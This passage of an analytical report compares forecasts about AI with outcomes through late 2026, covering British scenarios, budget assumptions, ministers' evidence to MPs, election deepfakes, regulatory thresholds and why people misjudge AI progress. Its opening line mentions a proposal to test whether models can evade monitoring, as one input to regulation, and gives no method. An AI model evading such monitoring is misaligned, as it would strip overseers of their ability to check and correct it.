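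Anthropic proposes combining tests of what a finished model can do, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to developing new systems. This combination is closer to what regulators care about, but it loses the main advantage of counting operations, because nobody can run those tests before training the model and people will disagree about the results.

### Britain's five scenarios for 2030

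The British government tried to avoid relying on a single forecast. In autumn 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, described five ways that AI might develop by 2030. It gave no probabilities and stressed that the scenarios weren't predictions, so we can't calculate a Brier score for them. We can still compare them with what had happened by late 2026.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Situation in late 2026 |
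|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Very capable open models cause serious harm through accidents and misuse | The best-known accident, at Hugging Face, involved a company's own models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Narrow but capable systems automate jobs, and the public turns against AI | No clear fall in total employment |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems are in many hands, and authorities can't keep up with misuse | A few companies control the strongest models |
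| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very general systems spread through the economy, and one may be too capable to evaluate fully | METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models for much of the year |
| AI Disappoints | AI is only somewhat better than in 2023, and businesses struggle to use it | Far too pessimistic about capability, partly right about business use |

AI capability in 2026 already looked most like the Knife Edge scenario, which was set four years later, but business use was closer to the AI Disappoints scenario. The five scenarios covered a wide range of outcomes, but they linked advanced capability to rapid use more tightly than the two have been linked so far. This mismatch matters less than it would in a forecast, because scenarios are useful for testing whether a policy would work in different futures. It would matter if officials prepared for each scenario only as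 a whole and never for a mixture of them.

Ministers have given little sign of which future they are planning for. In July 2026 they gave evidence to MPs about *AI Scenarios 2030*, a report by the technology department, the AI Security Institute and outside experts, which also has five scenarios. When the MP Justin Madders asked whether the government favoured one, the business minister Blair McDougall talked about attracting investment and didn't name one (transcript in House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

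Another MP, Charlie Maynard, quoted the report's warning that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the scenario was "pretty low-probability" but worth preparing for because the damage could be so great. This is a reasonable way to treat an unlikely disaster, but he gave no number or date, so nobody can later judge whether he had the probability right.

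### What budget forecasters expect from AI

Official budget forecasters do have to choose numbers, because a small change in economic growth has a large effect on tax revenue. The US Congressional Budget Office, which produces forecasts for Congress, assumed in February 2026 that generative AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 1% in total over a decade. This is close to Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7% over ten years. Briggs and Kodnani's 1.5 points a year would add up to

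1.015^10 − 1 = 16%

In November 2025, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility lowered its forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year, even after allowing for a modest boost from AI. It did so mainly because productivity growth had been weak for many years, even though forecasters had repeatedly expected it to recover.

So far, this caution fits the small effects executives have reported. Caution also makes sense for a budget office, because a government that plans on growth that never comes has to borrow more or cut spending. But both offices are forecasting five or ten years ahead, and we can't tell from a year or two of small effects whether their assumptions are right.

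The government wants to improve the AI skills of 10 million people by 2030. McDougall told the committee that, by his own rough estimate, this would add about £7.5 billion to the economy if it made them 1% more productive. The arithmetic is plausible, since £7.5 billion is £750 a person, or 1% of annual output of £75,000. The total gain would be about 0.25% of an economy of roughly £3 trillion. The 1% is uncertain, as he presented it as an assumption and gave no evidence for it.

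McDougall's plan also assumes that general skill in working with AI will last, even as models change quickly. He told the committee that anyone who gets to grips with AI this week will find that a new model overturns their understanding in a couple of months. He defended a new apprenticeship on the grounds that it teaches people how to work with AI in general. Skills such as checking answers or describing a task clearly may last, but this is less certain for skills that make up for the weaknesses of current models.

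### What ministers told MPs about jobs

MPs also asked what would happen to employment. Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, called the evidence that AI was reducing employment "quite inconclusive". She said wider economic problems explained the changes in some sectors better than AI did. Narayan went slightly further, saying UK data showed no net job loss and no systematic pattern by age, gender or place.

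This description of the total agrees with most of the evidence up to mid-2026. The statement about age deserves more caution, because Britain could later see the fall in early-career employment that researchers had already found in US jobs exposed to AI. Failing to find a pattern in the data is also weaker evidence than showing that none exists, particularly while few firms use AI intensively.

Narayan did explain why workers might worry. He said that the AI sector took about 180 days to add $1 billion of revenue in 2023 and less than two days in 2026. He also said that the jobs most exposed to AI were highly paid, knowledge-based and often done by women, whereas earlier technologies had tended to favour such workers. Revenue shows that customers are buying AI, and exposure shows that AI could do some of a job's tasks. But employers might use AI to produce more with the same staff, so neither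 point is a forecast of job losses.

The government was still developing ways to track AI's effects on jobs. Madders complained that its AI and future of work unit had produced little public information since a press release in January. Narayan answered that the unit had grown into an AI Economics Institute under the economist Simon Johnson, and that the institute had just published its first significant work on tracking those effects in real time. Dearden had launched a consultation on workplace monitoring that same day. The ministers acknowledged how little they knew, but they did not tell the committee what result would make them change policy, or by when.

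### The election fakes that mostly didn't matter

Officials have also expected too much. Britain, the US, India, the European Union and dozens of other places held elections in 2024, and many governments feared a flood of AI fakes. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that people would almost certainly use large language models to fabricate content before the country's next general election. It also expected deepfake campaigns to become more advanced.

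An early case seemed to confirm this. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that used an AI copy of Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. A political consultant had paid for the calls, and American regulators later fined him $6 million.

Researchers who studied the elections afterwards found many fakes but little sign that they had changed the results. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had affected the outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 examples from elections around the world and concluded that half were not meant to deceive. A candidate might have used AI to translate a speech,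 for instance. They also found that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated.

This evidence doesn't rule out that the fakes had an effect. Researchers can count viral posts but not messages in private groups, and they can't observe how a country would have voted without the fakes. Meta also has an interest in reporting that the problem on its own platforms was small. The warnings may have helped by prompting platforms and election officials to prepare. That is hard to test, because the record could look the same whether the warnings prevented harm or the harm was never coming.

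The National Cyber Security Centre correctly forecast that people would use AI to fabricate election content. The wider fear that these fakes would sway voters was mostly wrong for 2024, because people inferred the fakes' influence from how easy they were to make. This result applies to that year's tools and elections, and doesn't show that a campaign using much more capable agents would be equally harmless.

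### Can lawmakers fix the rules in time?

A law doesn't have to predict the future if lawmakers can revise the law later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as this kind of first step, starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later rules. On this view, the 10^26 threshold was a way to start collecting safety reports from the largest developers, not a forecast about 2026, and information like Kaplan's disclosure should lead to a better number. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

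The defence is strongest for duties where a somewhat wrong threshold does little harm. For example, a company that publishes a safety framework because of its largest model may apply much of it to smaller ones too. The defence is weaker where models below the threshold are exempt from a duty, because a serious incident could happen before the threshold is corrected.

How fast the correction comes depends on who can make it:

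| Change | Time taken |
|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to publication | nearly 39 months |
| Digital Omnibus on AI, from proposal to adoption | just over 6 months |
| Executive Order 14110, from signature to repeal | less than 15 months |

The EU amended its AI law in six months, six times as fast as it had written it, but the amendment mainly postponed deadlines, which is easier than agreeing on new duties. AI still changed a lot in those six months. When the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was less than three hours. When the amendment passed in May 2026, it was close to 16 hours. Executive orders are quicker to write, but a new president can cancel them just as quickly.

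Officials who have the power to change a threshold can do it faster than a legislature can pass another law. The European Commission can change the 10^25 line, and the American order gave the Secretary of Commerce similar power. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new number, which the legislature then has to pass. Officials could misuse this power or give in to lobbying, so legislators have some reason to keep it. But the computation needed for a given ability may fall severalfold in a year, so a number that only a legislature can change is likely to be out of date for much of the time it is in force.

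Britain has mostly not used thresholds. The AI Security Institute tests models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, although no law requires the companies to allow it. Narayan argued that this works because the companies value the institute's expertise, and that no country outside the US had obtained such access through legislation. Testers can adapt to a new model in weeks and don't need to predict its size.

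Voluntary access has its own weaknesses. Maynard told the committee that the institute could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, and offered to send the committee more detail. He accepted that Britain could not stop the models' release and called its access to them "very tenuous".

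## Why do beliefs about AI fall behind or run ahead of the facts?

A law can fall behind AI simply because it takes years to pass. Individuals can change their minds much faster, yet most forecasters expected too little of AI in 2025 and 2026, and some well-known people expected too much. Each of several common explanations for these errors fits some groups better than others.

### Old and free models

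In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argued that people understood AI so differently partly because they were using different products. Many had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before and laughed at its mistakes. Others paid for coding agents that could spend an hour reorganising a large program.

Willison (2026), a programmer responding to Karpathy, gave ChatGPT's voice mode as an example. People tend to assume that an AI they can talk to is the smartest one, but voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024, a date two years in the past.

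Few people pay for better models. OpenAI has more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about 6%, according to Axios. New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) cites Bank of America Institute figures showing that about 3% of US households were paying for AI in February 2026, not counting people whose employers or universities pay. That share had grown by only about a tenth in a year. Free ChatGPT users could send 10 messages every five hours before being switched to a weaker model, while a $20 subscription allowed up to 1,280 messages a day.

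*AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people who upgrade from free models quickly see what they had been missing, as we would expect if free models were the main problem. In March 2026, Scherr used software to put health questions to three OpenAI models and analysed 1,320 answers.

| Model | Who could use it in ChatGPT | Average length | Reading ease (higher is easier) |
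|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | free users, until February 2026 | 227 words | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | free users | 305 words | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | paying users | 423 words | 42.8 |

The paid model's answers were also less warm and scored higher on an automated measure of bias. The bias result is weak, because model choice and question wording together explained at most about 4% of the variation in those scores.

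Scherr didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the paid model may well have been more accurate. But someone comparing it with the newer free model would mainly have noticed longer answers. This fits another of Karpathy's points, that the most dramatic recent gains have not been in everyday requests for information, writing or advice. A subscription will probably change people's minds only if they give the model difficult work.

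The use of old and free models also can't explain the errors of people who had access to the best ones. The expert panel that badly underestimated progress on FrontierMath included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. And using weak models would lead people to expect too little of AI, so it can't explain why some expect too much.

### Uneven ability

Karpathy gave two reasons AI has improved most in technical work. Developers can automatically reward a model when its program passes a test, but they have no equally simple test of good writing. Businesses also pay well for coding tools, so AI companies put more effort into them. Most people don't see these gains. Axios reports that Americans most often use chatbots for basic information searches.

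Results from METR support the first reason. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in a METR test. Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

AI's ability is uneven even within programming. According to internal OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A programmer could therefore reach very different conclusions about AI depending on which of these tasks they gave it.

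Leading models also still fail at some tasks that most people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions modelled on widely shared social media posts about AI mistakes. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if some model had failed it, at least three out of four people had solved it, and a failure by a leading model would look absurd. They also wrote three close variants of each question, making 136 families of four.

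The researchers ran every question six times on each model. From these runs, they estimated how often the model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
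| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The last column is a severe test. If a model answers one version correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those runs, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose that a model makes one mistake in its 24 runs of a family. The version with the mistake scores 5/15, or one third, and the other three versions score 1. Multiplying the four gives the whole family a score of one third, even though 96% of the answers were correct.

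Asking the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same question again would hardly help. It had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of answering correctly all four times, so almost all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. Weaker models more often got a question right on one run and wrong on the next, which makes it harder for users to learn what these models can do.

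On the original questions that stayed in the test, a single person was right 91% of the time, less often than most of the leading models on one try. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants, so we don't know how consistent they would have been. The choice of questions also affected both people's and models' scores, because the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest and those that none of their test models failed.

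People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest tasks, though people found them easy, and 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception. A computer can easily check a count of the mugs in a picture against a known answer, so ease of checking can't fully explain where models do well.

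The amount of computation a model uses affects its performance greatly on some tasks and hardly at all on others. When researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on all 16 tries fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for questions about images. Someone using the low-effort setting could therefore greatly underestimate the model's ability in mathematics, while someone who tested it only on images would see little difference between the settings.

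AI models' mistakes spread easily online. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, a million questions produce 20,000 mistakes, and people need to share only a few of the silliest to make the model look useless. Impressive results spread too. Someone who has watched an agent reorganise a program may expect it to handle office work equally well. People who predicted that general-purpose agents would join the workforce in 2025 made roughly this mistake.

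AI's uneven ability can therefore explain why people expect too much as well as too little. It explains expert forecasts less well. If people judged AI mainly by their own line of work, computer scientists and economists should have made very different predictions, but the differences between professions on the expert panel were small. AI researchers also made some of their largest errors about mathematics, where answers are easier to check than in almost any other field.

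### Misjudging growth

Benchmark scores are easy to misread because equal gains in percentage points don't represent equal progress. Todd admits that he hadn't fully appreciated this in his early forecasts. He writes that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

Doubling works as a measure only for low scores, since a score of 60% can't double. A more general method is to convert a score p, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

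L = ln(p / (1 − p))

If a model's ability improves steadily, its score on a fixed test often rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. The log-odds scale turns a typical curve of this shape into a straight line. It gives these sizes for Todd's examples:

| Change in score | Percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
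| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |

A person who saw a model's score rise from 2% to 4% might conclude that it had barely improved, even though it had made nearly as much progress as a model that went from 10% to 20%.

Even the right scale would not have been enough to predict scores on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40% at the end of the year. Extending that trend to September 2026 gives 64% if it is linear in percentage points and 68% if it is linear in log-odds. The actual score was 94%. Most of the error came from progress speeding up, which neither method would have predicted.

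Time horizons show the same two problems. In March 2025 the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, up from about five minutes for GPT-4 two years earlier. Someone who expected the horizon to keep growing by 55 minutes every two years would have predicted

60 + 55 × 20/24 = 106 minutes

for November 2026, 20 months later. Someone who knew METR's long-run estimate, a doubling every seven months, would have predicted

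2^(20/7) = 7.2 hours

Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported up to 27 hours. The straight-line forecast was about four doublings too low. Using the seven-month doubling trend would have removed about half of that error. The other half came from the trend speeding up, since going from one hour to 27 in 20 months requires a doubling about every 4.2 months.

Some of that apparent acceleration may come from changes in the tasks. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The November figure came from another new set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the one-hour figure from March 2025.

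Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people matters less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But it would affect old and new models alike, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's harder tasks may have attracted more skilled people, which could still affect the trend, but this has not been tested.

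People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to continue it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. The faster the series grew, the more participants underestimated it.

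*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another example of people expecting linear growth when it is exponential. That is plausible for the general public, but participants in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment saw the numbers they were extrapolating from, while most people have never seen a series of AI scores. They may have no particular growth rate in mind and just assume that next year's AI will be much like this year's.

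Forecasters who understand exponential growth make a different mistake. They are too cautious about how fast it will be or how long it will last. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts were often halfway between the faster and slower trends. The expert panel expected the time horizon to keep doubling until the end of 2026 and then slow sharply. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, even a METR researcher who knew these figures well made software engineering forecasts in January 2026 that seemed "much too conservative" a month later. Such caution is often sensible, since every real exponential trend eventually slows.

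People can also read too much into exponential curves. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* interprets the seven-month doubling time as AI becoming "over three times more capable each year", and extends the trend to AI 200 times more capable than GPT-5 by 2030. But METR measured the length of tasks that models can do, and a model that can do a task three times as long isn't three times as capable in any general sense. The paper does add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

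Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. A benchmark-based estimate for the best models in September 2026 put the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with 80% success, at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

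A gap this large is a strong reason not to apply benchmark results directly to ordinary work. Its exact size is uncertain, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index, not measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible as set. If one task in five were impossible, no agent could be sure of reaching 80%, even on very short tasks. OpenAI's agents also completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests much greater ability than the 12-minute figure does. Naam's figures are better evidence that AI is unreliable at real work than that it can do only very short tasks.

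### What companies don't publish

Outsiders can't take account of models they know nothing about. For example, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some pre-training data on the company's internal models, including one it had not released. He warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of new AI as early as 2027, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

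Companies also control what independent evaluators can publish. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

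Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic's reason may be sincere, but keeping rivals from catching up is also in its commercial interest. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside AI companies. It also announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". More openness would let outsiders check such claims.

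Secrecy makes people less certain, but it doesn't explain most of the errors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled every argument. AI Digest readers had only public information, yet their median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was almost exactly right. OpenAI's Noam Brown had inside information and still didn't expect the company's agents to solve any of the Millennium problems.

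One would expect marketing to make people overestimate AI, and it probably did so for AI agents in 2025. Even so, company leaders predicted the next few months more accurately than most outside forecasters did.

### How newspapers covered AI

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that newspaper articles about AI used the language of disappointment more often than that of hype, although many people blame the news media for exaggerating AI. The study covered 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, a period that ended five months before ChatGPT appeared. Most of the articles used neither kind of language.

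More than half of the articles mentioned AI's technical limitations. The New York Times, for instance, described Watson, a system IBM had once promoted heavily, as an example of the "pitfalls of technological hype". Journalists rarely used the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", and those who did tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses. Readers of these newspapers were thus learning to expect less of AI shortly before its abilities began to exceed their expectations.

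Lower expectations didn't mean hostile coverage. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. Coverage also depended strongly on which people the journalists quoted:

| People quoted | Articles | Share mainly about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% |

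Articles that quote company sources may be more positive because of their subject, rather than because the sources influence journalists. An article about a new product will probably quote the people who made it, while one about surveillance may not. Coverage also varied by newspaper, with The Wall Street Journal focusing mainly on benefits in 58% of its articles, compared with 29% at The Washington Post.

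Other studies describe more enthusiastic coverage. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies and found that most of the research described "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". This is compatible with what Vicsek and colleagues found, because an article can approve of a useful product without predicting a revolution. Their study also covered only one year and three newspapers.

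Coverage from around the time of ChatGPT's launch is similarly mixed. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found both fascination with systems like ChatGPT and uncertainty about the future, with a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability". *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Some articles described language models as if they had human minds, but this was not the dominant style and varied more by outlet than by region.

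These studies measured newspaper coverage but not readers' beliefs. The public generally expected slower AI progress than experts did. If media hype had strongly influenced the public, we would instead expect people with no professional knowledge of AI to have made the most optimistic forecasts. News coverage may have affected how people feel about AI, but hype can't explain why so many expected too little of it.

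### Earlier hype made doubt reasonable

AI has a long history of high expectations followed by disappointment. People who remembered IBM's Watson, or Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, had good reason to distrust the next promise. That distrust can make even people who reason well slow to recognise real progress.

A simple rule for learning from a track record shows how this can happen. If s out of n similar claims have come true, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next one will come true as

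(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose someone has heard ten bold claims about AI and two came true. They would put the chance that the next claim comes true at 3/12, or 25%. If the next five all come true, their estimate rises to 8/17, or 47%, so they would still think the sixth was slightly more likely to fail than to come true. Someone who started following AI only when those five claims appeared would give the sixth a chance of 6/7, or 86%.

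Discounting every claim about AI because of past hype wrongly treats them all as equally informative. Past hype is a good reason to doubt a chief executive's promise about next year, but a poor reason to dismiss a test result that others can repeat. In 2021, for example, it was reasonable to be sceptical that AI would soon transform programming, but less reasonable to ignore the published results for Codex.

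Some forecasters underestimated AI without being sceptical of new technology in general. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts expected too little of AI but far too much of clean hydrogen. A learned distrust of hype should have made them cautious about both.

### Can people correct their beliefs?

Psychologists have had mixed success in correcting exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that neither special instructions nor everyday experience with growth improved people's answers. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues had better results by telling Americans to avoid the bias. Participants expected COVID-19 to spread faster and supported social distancing more. Neither experiment was about AI, and warning people about growth doesn't help them judge how long a trend will last.

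Information about AI has also had mixed effects. Telling Italian firms how many of their competitors used advanced technology did not clearly change their plans for AI. But AI Digest's participants who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 results forecast FrontierMath much better than those who answered earlier. The announcement included a result on FrontierMath itself, which left little room for interpretation. The comparison between earlier and later participants was not an experiment, though, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

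How a company presents a chatbot can matter too. In the small "black box" experiment, people divided work between humans and AI more sensibly when the AI seemed less human. Making a chatbot seem less human costs almost nothing to try, but companies may be reluctant if customers like products that seem human.

Experience with AI does not reliably improve people's understanding of it. Frequent users were no better than others at explaining how a chatbot produces its answers, and experienced users were no better at predicting its choices. Regularly scoring one's own forecasts may work better. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected his mistakes about benchmark scores and the faster trend, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, though this is one person's account of his own progress. People can also recognise an error and still repeat it, as the METR researcher's title,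 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, illustrates.

Governments and companies are now paying for training on a larger scale. Axios reports that the US Labor Department published a national AI literacy framework in February 2026. In June, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped raise $500 million for RAISE US, a programme to retrain workers. Such programmes are mainly meant to help people work with AI. Someone can learn to use a chatbot well without getting better at judging what the next one will do. A fairer test would be to ask trainees and a randomly chosen comparison group to predict how a model will do on specific tasks, both before the course and several months after it.

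The delay in that test matters because correct information about AI goes out of date quickly. If time horizons double every four months, a figure that was right when someone learned it will be an eighth of the correct figure a year later. A course on what AI can do should also teach people to check how recent their information is.
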